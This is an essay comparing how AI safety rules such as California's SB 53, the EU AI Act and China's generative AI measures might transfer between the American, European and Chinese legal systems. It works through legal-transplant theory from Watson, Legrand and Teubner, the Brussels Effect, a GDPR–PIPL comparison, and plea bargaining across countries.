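# Can AI safety rules move between the American, European and Chinese legal systems?

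## What a legal transplant is, and how the US, the EU and China make safety rules

Suppose China's legislature enacted a word-for-word Chinese translation of California's frontier AI law. What would change in China?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires certain large developers of frontier models to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and to report some kinds of safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, and statutes usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The state's Attorney General enforces these duties by suing for a civil penalty. The bill's drafters had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million by the time a California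 State Assembly committee analysed it.

These provisions would be easy to translate into Chinese. But California's Attorney General is an elected official who argues before courts that the governor does not control, and China has neither such an office nor such courts. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public already need a regulator's clearance before launch, which SB 53 does not require. So a Chinese copy of SB 53 would leave developers' existing duties in place and add a duty to publish. Whether that duty had any effect would depend on factors outside SB 53.

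Lawyers have argued about cases like this for about fifty years. The argument matters for AI safety because the United States, the European Union and China are all writing rules about evaluations, incident reporting and liability for harm. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

### Transplants, traditions and practice

Comparative lawyers call this kind of borrowing a legal transplant. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, uses the term for transferring rules and institutions from one legal system to another. The system a rule comes from is the source system, and the one that adopts it is the receiving system. The surgical metaphor suits a single transfer better than a slow spread of ideas, and many lawyers outside the common-law world prefer to speak of the "circulation of legal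 models".

Countries have sometimes enacted foreign laws word for word, or nearly so. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) describes how the French civil code of 1804 spread across Europe with Napoleon's armies. Poland put it into force in French, without a translation. After Napoleon fell, the Netherlands and later Italy wrote codes that were largely translations of the French one, though French armies no longer forced them to.

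A doctrinal tradition is the established set of concepts, sources and methods that a legal system's lawyers use to read and apply rules. English judges built up the common law case by case, and British rule spread it abroad. Civil law descends from Roman law as medieval universities taught it, and most countries in that tradition have since written it into codes. The tradition matters because every statute leaves gaps. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which closely resembles SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An Illinois judge who has to decide what was foreseeable can draw on more than a century of negligence cases, which a judge in Hangzhou applying the same wording would not have.

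The law on the books is the enacted text, and the law in practice is what officials, firms and courts do with it. Even neighbouring countries that share a legal tradition can apply the same text differently. Article 1384 of the French code dealt with damage done by things in a person's custody. French courts developed it into a general system of strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless, as fault liability requires. Italy and the Netherlands had imported the French model, but their courts did not do this. Courts abroad often followed the code's wording more closely than French courts did, as Graziadei notes, so a faithful copy could still leave victims worse off than the original.

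A rule also needs courts, regulators, procedures, professions and incentives to make it work. The three systems differ more in these than in the wording of their AI rules.

### The United States

American safety law relies heavily on lawsuits after someone is hurt. The law of negligence and defective products is mostly common law, and mostly state law. An injured person sues the maker, and if the case reaches trial, a lay jury will often decide whether the maker was careless and how much it owes. Before trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, is far broader in the US than anything in continental Europe or China. It may matter more for safety than the verdict, because a developer that releases a model despite a bad test result has to consider that a jury may read its internal emails.

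*California SB 53* (2025) fits this setting. Its findings state the Legislature's intent to create "more transparency", which is useful only if people outside the company can use it. California has many such people, including reporters, investors, the Attorney General, and plaintiffs' lawyers who may try to hold a company to its published safety promises in a separate lawsuit.

States can also pass their own safety laws, unless Congress overrides them. California, New York and Illinois have each done so for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Both descriptions are partly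 right, because the three laws share a template but only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

Federal agencies also write binding safety rules. They normally have to publish a draft and consider comments, and people affected by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that tried to extend an old law to AI evaluations would now run a greater risk of losing in court. Presidents can act faster by executive order, but their successors can revoke those orders. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares the AI rules of five countries and blocs, gives the example of President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of advanced systems to report the computing power they used in training. President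 Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### The European Union

The EU tries to make products safe mainly before they are sold. Member states make most of the private law, and most of them have civil codes, with Ireland and Cyprus as the main common-law exceptions. Professional judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, and claimants have much less power than in America to go through the other side's files. Manufacturers therefore fear lawsuits less, and the EU relies more on product regulation.

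The central procedure is conformity assessment. EU legislators set broad safety requirements for a type of product, such as lifts or toys. Standards bodies then write technical standards, and a product that meets the official ones is presumed to comply with the requirements. The manufacturer tests the product itself or, for riskier goods, pays an accredited outside body to examine it. It then compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows it to sell the product across the single market. National inspectors later check products on sale and can order them withdrawn.

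The EU AI Act grew out of this system. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes it as a product-safety law to which the European Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda, against pressure from the European Commission. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the negotiators added separate rules for such models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The threshold for these extra duties is 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, reportedly a midpoint between the 10^24 and 10^26 that the Parliament and the Commission were arguing over.

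Supervision of these models is also unusual for a product law, because the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees them across the Union rather than leaving this to national inspectors. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, tried to measure the transatlantic contrast by using a computer to compare the vocabulary of the AI Act with that of four executive orders that President Trump issued in January and July 2025. Words like "conformity", "provider" and "high-risk" were frequent in the AI Act, while "policy", "leadership" and "promote" dominated the orders. Nizza takes this as evidence that European legal reasoning sets binding duties in advance, while American legal reasoning leaves agencies to react. I doubt that word counts can support that conclusion. An executive order is an instruction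 to government departments, so in any country it will contain more about policy than about providers. Comparing the AI Act with SB 53 would probably have shown a smaller gap.

### China

German law influenced China's private law by way of Japan. The drafters of Japan's civil code of 1898 worked largely from the German model, and China's last imperial government based its draft code of 1911 on the Japanese one, as Graziadei recounts. The Republic of China enacted a code in the same tradition around 1930. The Communists abolished it on the mainland in 1949, and Soviet law was the main influence for some decades afterwards. The Civil Code in force since 2021 still opens with a general part, as the German code does.

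China's AI safety rules, though, come mostly from ministries rather than from the code. The most important regulator for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and issued the final version with six other bodies that July. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the main control, which requires a service that could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator before launch. Zhang regards this as a licence in effect, and in 2024 she knew of no other country that demanded one. National standards supply the technical detail. Many are formally voluntary, but a company that needs an official's approval has good reason to follow them.

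Courts play a smaller part. The Supreme People's Court instructs lower courts how to apply a law by issuing "interpretations", general texts written in numbered articles like a statute. Chinese judges therefore often receive guidance before the relevant cases reach them, whereas American judges develop it from past cases. Chinese claimants have nothing like American discovery. A company can challenge a particular official decision in court, but courts cannot strike down a ministry's regulation, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

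Party policy can take effect before any rule is written. By February 2023, before China had any generative AI rules, officials had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. Policy can also leave written rules only partly enforced. Zhang argues that the 2023 rules gave the public little protection and served mostly to signal support for the industry. In her view, the Chinese state has little reason to be strict with AI companies because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. Other observers have worried that the same rules would smother Chinese developers. Zhang also describes a government crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 that moved faster than any American or European regulator could have. The wording of a Chinese rule is therefore a poor guide to how strictly officials will enforce it a year later.

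China has no nationwide law dedicated to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November, confirms. The day before, an official of the state planning agency had promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. In March the justice minister had spoken of accelerating research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), and in May the cabinet had put the subject on its legislative agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's standing committee closed its session on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, Antarctica and water but none on AI, although the committee did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Meanwhile,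 cities and provinces have started drafting their own rules, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, presents as exploratory steps toward national regulation.

A Chinese version of SB 53 would therefore be the country's first national AI statute and would formally outrank the ministries' rules, but it would still need an enforcer. The closest equivalent to California's Attorney General might be the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, which can sue in the public interest in some fields. The November session passed a law on such suits. Others who make disclosure effective in California, such as reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers, have far less freedom to work in China.

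### Why "common law against civil law" is too crude

How a safety rule works depends at least as much on public law as on private law, the law between citizens. Public law covers who may issue the rule, who can challenge an official's decision, and whether the judge who hears the challenge is independent of the government. Classifying the US as a common-law system and the EU and China as civil-law systems describes their private law, so it is not enough to show that safety rules would move more easily between the EU and China than between either of them and the US.

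| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private law | Mostly judge-made, state by state | Civil codes in most member states | Civil code of German descent |
| Main point of control | After harm, in court | Before sale | Before launch |
| Who enforces the main AI rules | State attorneys general | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other AI | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries |
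| What courts can do to regulators | Strike down rules and decisions | Annul rules and decisions | Review single decisions, but not strike down ministry rules |

The systems that resemble each other differ from row to row. Europe and China are alike in their private law and in acting early, but Europe is closer to the United States on the power of courts over regulators. Chun and colleagues make the third pairing, likening China's practice of writing a separate rule for each kind of AI to the American approach and contrasting both with the EU's single law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* groups the three systems in much the same way.

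Taiwan still uses the Republic of China's civil code, which the Communists abolished on the mainland, so its private law and China's have a common origin. That shared origin is little reason to expect a safety regulator in Taipei to behave like one in Beijing. Economists who sort countries by "legal origin" seem to have noticed this difficulty. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt reports that they place Taiwan in the German family with Japan and South Korea, while their earlier work grouped China with Cuba and North Korea.

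The old distinction between judges who start from a code and judges who start from earlier cases may still matter a good deal for liability rules, which are part of private law.

### The AI rules that recur

Six sets of rules come up again and again in the comparison.

- SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) calls a new baseline for transparency.
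- The RAISE Act is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which now follows much the same template as SB 53.
- The Illinois law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled largely on the other two; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty a year later.
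- The EU AI Act is a regulation of 2024 that binds companies directly in every member state.
- The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary text that gives developers one way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties.
- China's generative AI rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, together with the national standards that fill them in.

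### Four views of what happens to a borrowed rule

Scholars of older transplants would disagree about the Chinese SB 53. Some hold that rules move regardless of legal tradition, a view that goes back to the legal historian Alan Watson. They argue that lawyers have always borrowed from systems quite unlike their own, and that Chinese lawyers could do it again. Others, of whom Pierre Legrand is the best known, hold that only the wording moves, and that Chinese lawyers and officials would make a different law out of the same sentences.

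Others take a middle position and think that whether a transplant works depends on the receiving country's politics and institutions. They would ask whether the Cyberspace Administration, the party and the developers had any reason to make the law work. If not, they would expect what the political economist Andrew Walter calls mock compliance, in which a country formally adopts an international standard but avoids it in practice.

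The remaining view is that countries can coordinate without copying each other's rules. California could keep SB 53 and China could keep its own law, and the two could agree on when complying with one counts as complying with the other. Regulators call this arrangement equivalence.

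## The view that rules move whatever the legal tradition

Alan Watson first argued in a short book of 1974 that most of the law in force in most countries began somewhere else. The book met with both praise and outrage, and he held to the argument in the second edition of *Legal Transplants* (Watson, 1993). In his view, lawmakers usually take laws from other societies rather than develop them from their own society's experience, so most law operates in a place quite unlike the one it was written for.

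In Watson's view, lawmakers borrow rules because it spares them the effort of devising their own, even though a borrowed rule may not serve the public or even the ruling elite. "Thinking is hard", he wrote in a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*. What lawmakers borrow depends heavily on what is easily available. *Legal Transplants and Legal Development* (Mousourakis, 2013) sets out the influences Watson identified. Lawmakers prefer written rules that they can find and understand. Having borrowed from a system once, they tend to go back to it, even for a rule that doesn't fit. Chance also matters, because a library may hold one country's code and not another's. A prestigious source also lends authority, so for centuries the fact that a rule was Roman counted as an argument for adopting it.

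In this theory, legal tradition mainly steers lawyers toward a source. Watson (1995) argues in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formats* that lawyers' professional culture determines which systems they borrow from and how much. That culture doesn't stop them from borrowing across traditions. One of Watson's examples is the trust, which South Africa took from English law although the foundations of its private law are Roman-Dutch.

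Once a rule is in place, it tends to stay. Most rules have no direct effect on most people's lives, and ruling groups like stability, so few people push for a better one. For example, a set of Visigothic rules on property between spouses outlasted the Visigothic kingdom, which fell in the eighth century. The rules spread from the Visigoths to the rest of the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states.

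### Roman law after Rome

Watson's largest example is the revival of Roman law. Around 1070, scholars in Bologna began teaching from the law books of the emperor Justinian, who had died five centuries earlier. The books no longer had legal force there, and at first no ruler backed the teaching. But other universities took up the subject, and their graduates became the administrators, judges and advocates of continental Europe, as Graziadei recounts. They used the law they knew. Catholic, Calvinist and Lutheran countries all adopted Roman law, in farming regions as well as trading cities, and parts of Germany still applied it directly in the late nineteenth century. Many of the rules were badly out of date by then. Mousourakis argues that lawyers had adopted them because they thought Roman law superior as a system, whatever the merits of a particular rule.

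This could hardly have happened if a law had to match the society that uses it. But Roman law did not spread evenly. England had strong central courts early on, staffed by lawyers who had mostly learned their trade in practice, and English law stayed largely separate. Much of the continent had no comparable courts or body of law to compete with Justinian's. The legal historian Paul Koschaker denied that Europe had freely chosen Roman law, calling its reception a historical necessity. The spread of Roman law may therefore owe less to prestige than Watson thought, and more to the absence of a local rival.

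### Turkey's Swiss code

Roman law took centuries to spread, but Turkey replaced its private law in a single year. In 1926 its parliament passed nearly word-for-word translations of the Swiss Civil Code and most of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which covers contracts and debts. The new republic wanted to catch up with Europe and remove religion from its law, and it lacked the experts to draft its own codes.

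The Turkish government said it had chosen the Swiss codes because they were the most recent and most accomplished available. Atamer (2012), in *Turkish Civil Code and the Turkish Code of Obligations*, gives further reasons. The justice minister had studied in French-speaking Switzerland. Many Turkish lawyers could already read legal French, because the Ottoman Empire had borrowed French codes. The Swiss codes were also about a third shorter than the German one, and Switzerland had stayed out of the First World War. Most of these reasons concern access, habit and luck, as Watson's theory would predict.

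Luck also affected the wording. The Swiss code has official texts in German, French and Italian, which do not always agree, and the 26 members of the translating commission worked only from the French. *A Legal System Based on Translation* (Örücü, 2013) gives an example from the first article. In cases the code does not cover, the German text refers judges to established doctrine and tradition, while the French text refers them to doctrine and case law. Turkey therefore enacted a rule that gave more weight to precedent and less to custom than the German version would have. This happened to suit the reformers, who wanted to get rid of the old customary law.

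The law of contracts and debts caused little trouble, and even its provisions on interest met no resistance. But many couples kept marrying only before an imam, although this was punishable by up to six months in prison. Parliament eventually passed nine special acts, the last in 1991, so that parents in such unions could register their children as legitimate. Aslan (2005), in *Rückfahrkarte*, concludes that people largely ignored the Swiss marriage law. The rules on land failed because buyers had to enter their purchase in a property register, which Turkey didn't have. Its courts spent decades working out how to treat unregistered sales.

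Even so, Atamer found that Swiss and Turkish law still corresponded closely in text and practice more than eighty years later. Conditions that Watson's theory doesn't require helped the transplant. A one-party state suppressed opposition until 1946, and German professors driven out by the Nazis trained the first generation of Turkish jurists.

The Swiss rules seem to have worked best where lawyers, judges and merchants were their main users. They worked worst where ordinary people could manage without them, or where they relied on an office that did not exist. Frontier AI developers are more like the merchants, since there are few of them and they employ lawyers. But a duty to have an outsider test a model is more like the land rule, because it assumes a competent tester is available.

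Watson never expected a borrowed rule to work exactly as it had at home, so Legrand's objection that a rule's meaning changes when it crosses a border weakens his view less than it seems to. A more serious limitation is that Watson mostly studied private law in Western countries. One of the three systems here is China's, and AI safety rules are mainly instructions from the state to companies. The evidence on such instructions comes mostly from research on EU regulation.

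### How markets spread EU rules

EU rules can spread even if nobody abroad admires them. Bradford (2012) named this process in *The Brussels Effect*. A company that must meet an EU rule to sell in Europe may find it cheapest to meet the same rule everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels Effect, and it requires no action by foreign parliaments. It also requires no treaty or threat of sanctions, as Columbia Law School's summary of Bradford's article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, explains. The de jure Brussels Effect occurs when another state enacts a similar rule because of the EU's example or influence.

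Bradford expects this only under certain conditions. The market must be large enough that companies will not leave. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to turn market size into influence, a capacity that states choose to build, according to an article in the Revue Européenne du Droit. The state must also want strict rules, because a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere does not have to change anything to meet a lax one. And the rule must concern something that can't easily move away. Investors can take their capital to another country, but a company that wants to reach European consumers has to comply with European law.

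The last condition is that selling one version everywhere must be cheaper than selling two. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this condition to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. Suppose a company sells hiring software in Europe and Brazil. If an EU rule affects how the company collects its training data, a separate Brazilian version would need its own data and its own model, so the company will probably build one system for both. If the rule only requires an on-screen notice, the company can leave the notice out in Brazil. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the Act's requirements on data, risk management and robustness to spread more readily than its duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

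Companies sometimes keep different versions of their policies for different regions. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only to users outside Europe.

### How EU rules get into foreign statutes

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect:

- **Blueprint.** A state copies an EU rule because it expects the rule to serve its own aims. This is the channel closest to Watson's account.
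- **Multilateralism.** The EU gets its approach into an international standard or agreement, which other states then follow.
- **De facto effect.** Companies that already follow the EU rule lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case, an EU scheme for environmental management that became the international standard ISO 14001 in 1996.
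- **Conditionality.** The EU offers a reward, such as easier trade, to states with similar rules.

They also warn that a resemblance between two laws doesn't prove that one was borrowed from the other. Two governments facing the same problem may arrive at the same rule independently, especially with a technology as new as AI.

China has mostly adopted EU rules through the blueprint channel. Drawing on Bradford's later book, Siegmann and Anderljung list Chinese rules on data protection, chemicals, toy safety, competition, mergers and the labelling of genetically modified organisms, and they report that China often copied soon after the EU acted. Ma Xiuhong, a former vice-minister of commerce, said openly that China's Antimonopoly Law had borrowed from European competition law. Siegmann and Anderljung found far fewer cases in the United States, although the EU's chemicals regulation influenced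 reforms in California, Massachusetts and Maine.

The list is good evidence that a Communist state with weak courts can borrow from the EU, but weaker evidence that legal tradition makes no difference. China and the EU both tend to control products before sale, and this similarity could be one reason China borrows more from the EU than the United States does. The list also includes only successes, and nobody seems to have counted the EU rules that China considered and rejected.

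### Data protection in the EU and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive that had already spread widely. In 2012, the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf compared 33 privacy laws from outside Europe, looking for ten elements that appeared in the directive but not in earlier international texts on privacy. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, nineteen of the laws contained at least seven of the ten. That much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

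The GDPR also put pressure on other countries by letting personal data flow freely from the EU to a country once the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. Japan strengthened its law and obtained such a decision. China has not obtained one, so this reward probably does little to explain China's law. But the Commission did hold policy dialogues with China and help fund the work that led to its Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which requires users' consent and forbids excessive data collection.

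China adopted its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in 2021. Much of it would be familiar to a European privacy lawyer, though the details differ. Both the PIPL and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation define personal information as information about an identified or identifiable person. Both require companies to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose, assess the impact of risky processing in advance, and give notice of data breaches. They also give people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data.

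| | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Companies abroad | Applies if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour | Applies if they offer goods or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour |
| Use without consent | Several grounds, including a company's "legitimate interests" | Several grounds, but no "legitimate interests" |
| Fully automated decisions | Limits those with serious effects on a person | Lets people refuse those with major effects, and bans unreasonable price differences |
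| Sending data abroad | Free to approved countries, otherwise with safeguards such as standard contracts | Official security assessment, certification or standard contract; the largest holders must store data in China |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Enforcer | Independent data protection authorities | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries |

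European companies rely on "legitimate interests" for much of their routine processing, such as fraud checks. China's law omits that ground, so in China they have to find another or ask for consent. The storage rule is meant to keep data within the reach of the Chinese state, a purpose the GDPR doesn't share. China's drafters evidently knew the European model well and chose which parts to adopt.

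Critics object that such similar words bind the two states very differently. Siegmann and Anderljung say that the PIPL puts no restraints on government use of data. This overstates the gap in the text, because a section on state bodies forbids them to process more data than their legal duties require. But a state body need not tell people about the processing if doing so would hinder its work. If it breaks the law, its superiors or the data regulator can order it to stop and can discipline the officials responsible, but no independent authority oversees those superiors or the regulator.

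In the EU, judges can overrule the legislature. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store records of everybody's calls. A European who objects to state surveillance can go to a court that might stop it, while a Chinese citizen has little hope of that. The contrast is not total, since the GDPR leaves policing to a separate directive, does not cover national security, and lets member states exempt public bodies from fines.

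Defenders of the transplant view can accept all this and reply that companies' duties converged anyway. A retailer with customers in Munich and Shanghai needs an inventory of its data, a way to delete records on request and a procedure for assessing risks, and it can use much of the same system in both places. China also enforces these duties. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking the PIPL and two other data laws. The investigation had begun two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, so the regulator may have had reasons besides privacy.

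The reply is fairly strong for AI safety, where most of the rules also bind companies. It would not apply to a model that a government builds or uses for itself.

### What this predicts for AI rules

If Watson was right, AI safety rules should spread widely and quickly. Lawmakers who face a new problem and have few specialists will copy an existing text that they can read and that comes from a place they respect. Such texts should move between common-law and civil-law countries almost as easily as within either group, and a country's legal tradition should mainly affect whose text it picks. Some copies are likely to contain provisions that make little sense in their new setting, like the Turkish duty to use a land register that did not exist.

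The market version supports narrower predictions. Companies should apply a safety rule worldwide if it governs how they train a frontier model, because training a second model costs far more than building a second interface. The effect should be weaker where companies already make separate products for one country, as Siegmann and Anderljung say they often do for China. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style AI rules. They added that China had already begun to write its own rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which left less room for foreign ones, much as England's courts had left less room for Roman law.

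The three American frontier laws share a template, which fits Watson's account. But all three states are common-law jurisdictions, so the laws don't test his claim that rules move whatever the legal tradition. Testing it would require a rule that moves between the American, European and Chinese systems.

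## The view that only the wording moves

Pierre Legrand, a French comparative lawyer at the Sorbonne, answered Watson in 1997 with an article called "The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'". He accepted that lawmakers copy foreign texts all the time, but he thought the text was only part of a rule and that nobody could copy the rest. On his view, even if China copied a Californian AI safety rule word for word, no transplant would have taken place.

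In *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the authorised Portuguese translation, Legrand argues that a rule consists of words plus a meaning, since words with no meaning are not a rule. The words never settle the meaning completely, so someone has to interpret them, and interpreters bring assumptions they mostly don't notice. They pick these up at law school and, in Legrand's view, long before it. He writes that every English child is already a common lawyer in the making. When a legislature copies a foreign rule, it gets the words but not their original interpreters, so local lawyers supply a meaning from their own culture. Legrand therefore counts the original and the copy as two different rules, with the same words but different meanings.

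His main example comes from England. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people with a public-law complaint against an official body had to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. The French had long separated public from private disputes, but they had judges with expertise in government to hear the public ones. England had neither that tradition nor such judges, and its lawyers argued at length about which cases were public and which were private.

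Legrand also attacks Watson's response to an account of English and Scottish teams trying to unify their contract law. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission recalled that the two teams approached what looked like common ground with opposite habits of thought. Watson found this too academic, saying that practising lawyers and businessmen notice differences in rules but hardly ever notice habits of thought. Legrand thinks the rules differ because of those habits.

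### Watson's reply

Watson (2001), in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe*, replied that he saw "no substance, just big words" in Legrand's article. He complained that Legrand had misquoted him by cutting his sentence about the "borrowing and longevity of rules and institutions" down to the borrowing of rules. Watson had also said for decades that a transplanted rule was not the same as it had been at home.

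Watson compared himself to a grower who sells tomato seedlings. A buyer plants one in different soil with different fertiliser, and it may flourish or wither. As Watson understood Legrand's reasoning, the buyer has not transplanted a tomato.

He concluded that Watson and Legrand were largely arguing about different things. Watson called the copying itself a transplant, while Legrand reserved the word for a copy that kept its original meaning. Foljanty (2015) reads the quarrel similarly in *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation*. She calls both positions quite extreme and thinks Legrand mainly wanted lawyers to treat law as part of a culture.

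Watson and Legrand still disagree on some points once the definitions are clear. Watson expected a shared text to make two systems much more alike, and thought it might even lead their lawyers to reason about it in similar ways. Legrand expected people in each culture to adopt the words and go on thinking as before. Only evidence could settle this, and Legrand offered little. When he argued that Roman rules on sale had become different rules in old French law and in the Prussian code of 1794, he admitted that his claim went beyond the empirical proof.

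Legrand's definition is also too broad, because it covers changes within a single legal system. If a rule becomes a new rule whenever its interpreters change their minds, then French judges replaced Article 1384 of their own code when they developed strict liability from it. A regulator who borrows a rule needs to know how far its meaning will shift and in which direction, and Legrand gives little help with either.

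### Good faith in Britain

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist then at the London School of Economics, thought Watson had neglected the ties between law and the rest of society. He also thought Legrand treated a culture as an indivisible whole, which made it hard to explain why so many transfers had gone smoothly.

In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) proposed that a foreign rule acts as an irritant. Lawyers have to rework their own concepts to make room for it, and they change the rule in the process. If the rule is closely tied to a practice outside the law, such as the way companies deal with their suppliers, the people in that practice will react too, following their own logic, and their reactions will bring new disputes to the courts. Nobody can plan the outcome. Teubner expected the most resistance where these ties were tight.

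His example was a 1993 EU directive on consumer contracts, which Britain put into its own law the following year. The directive targets terms that, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", heavily disadvantage the consumer. Good faith was central to contract law in continental Europe, but British judges had resisted it. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

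German courts had used the good faith clause of their civil code to add duties that the parties had never written down, to stop people abusing their rights, and to rewrite contracts after upheavals such as the hyperinflation of 1923. Professors then sorted the decisions into an elaborate system. Teubner argued that these duties suited the German economy, in which companies, banks and suppliers worked together for long periods and trade associations negotiated standard terms. British companies had more impatient investors, and their trade associations were weak. British judges could even count a term's use across a whole trade against it, as Teubner thought they had in a 1983 case about seed. In Germany it made no difference whether one company or a whole trade had drafted the terms.

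He therefore expected British judges to work from the facts of each case and apply different rules to different relationships, such as landlord and tenant. They would use good faith to restrain powerful companies rather than to make companies cooperate. They would also have to decide for themselves what was fair, because no trade association had negotiated it. An attempt to make European contract law uniform would thus create new differences between Britain and Germany.

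The clause reached the House of Lords in 2001, in *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank*. One of the bank's loan terms let it go on charging interest after a court had ordered a borrower to repay by instalments, so borrowers who paid every instalment on time found that they still owed money. Lord Bingham took good faith to mean "fair and open dealing", without using the German categories, and he and his colleagues found the term fair. He saw no need to ask the European Court of Justice what the test meant, because he thought its wording was not reasonably open to differing interpretations. He is a good example of what Legrand describes, an interpreter who doesn't notice his own assumptions.

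The European Court set its own test in a 2013 Spanish mortgage case, telling judges to ask whether a fair-minded trader could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Britain's Supreme Court applied this test two years later in *ParkingEye v Beavis*, and most of the judges upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed at a retail park.

English judges also found a duty of good faith in some contracts that the directive didn't cover. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013), a High Court judge implied one into a deal to distribute Manchester United toiletries, noting that EU legislation had already brought the idea into English law. In 2019 another judge found the same duty in the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches, many of whom it had blamed for losses that existed only in its faulty software.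 Judges find such a duty mainly in long-term contracts that depend on trust, and the Court of Appeal has warned against turning it into a general principle.

Teubner was right about the style of reasoning and about the side effects. He was less accurate about what the clause would do for consumers, who lost both of the leading cases. The regulator also got many companies to rewrite their terms without going to court, so enforcement relied less on judges than he had expected. British law ended up closer to that of its neighbours than his theory suggests, because until Britain left the EU, the European Court could tell British and German judges what the words meant. The United States, the EU and China share no such court, so if they all enacted the same AI safety duty, nothing comparable would keep its meaning consistent.

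### Plea bargaining in four countries

Unlike good faith, which moved because a directive required it, plea bargaining moved largely because overloaded courts wanted it. In the American version, the accused pleads guilty, and in return the prosecutor drops or reduces charges or recommends a particular sentence. *From Legal Transplants to Legal Translations* (Langer, 2004) examines whether the practice was making criminal procedure in Germany, Italy, Argentina and France American.

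The same article in Spanish, *De los trasplantes legales a las traducciones legales* (Langer, 2018), contrasts two ideas of a criminal case that gave good reason to expect trouble. Americans see a dispute between two parties before a passive judge, so the parties can settle it. In the other four countries, lawyers traditionally saw an official inquiry into the truth, run by impartial officials who were not supposed to bargain over it. Those countries had no guilty plea. A confession was evidence, and the court still had to decide what had happened.

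Each country found its own way round this.

| | What the accused does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| United States: plea bargaining | Pleads guilty | No trial; fewer or lesser charges, or a recommended sentence |
| Germany: *Absprache* | Confesses in court | A shorter trial; the judge promises a maximum sentence |
| Italy: *patteggiamento* | Agrees a sentence with the prosecutor | No trial; the judge checks the file and applies a reduced sentence |
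| Argentina: *procedimiento abreviado* | Accepts the facts and his part in them | The court decides from the written file of the investigation |
| France: *composition pénale* | Admits a less serious offence | A fine, unpaid work or similar, but no prison |

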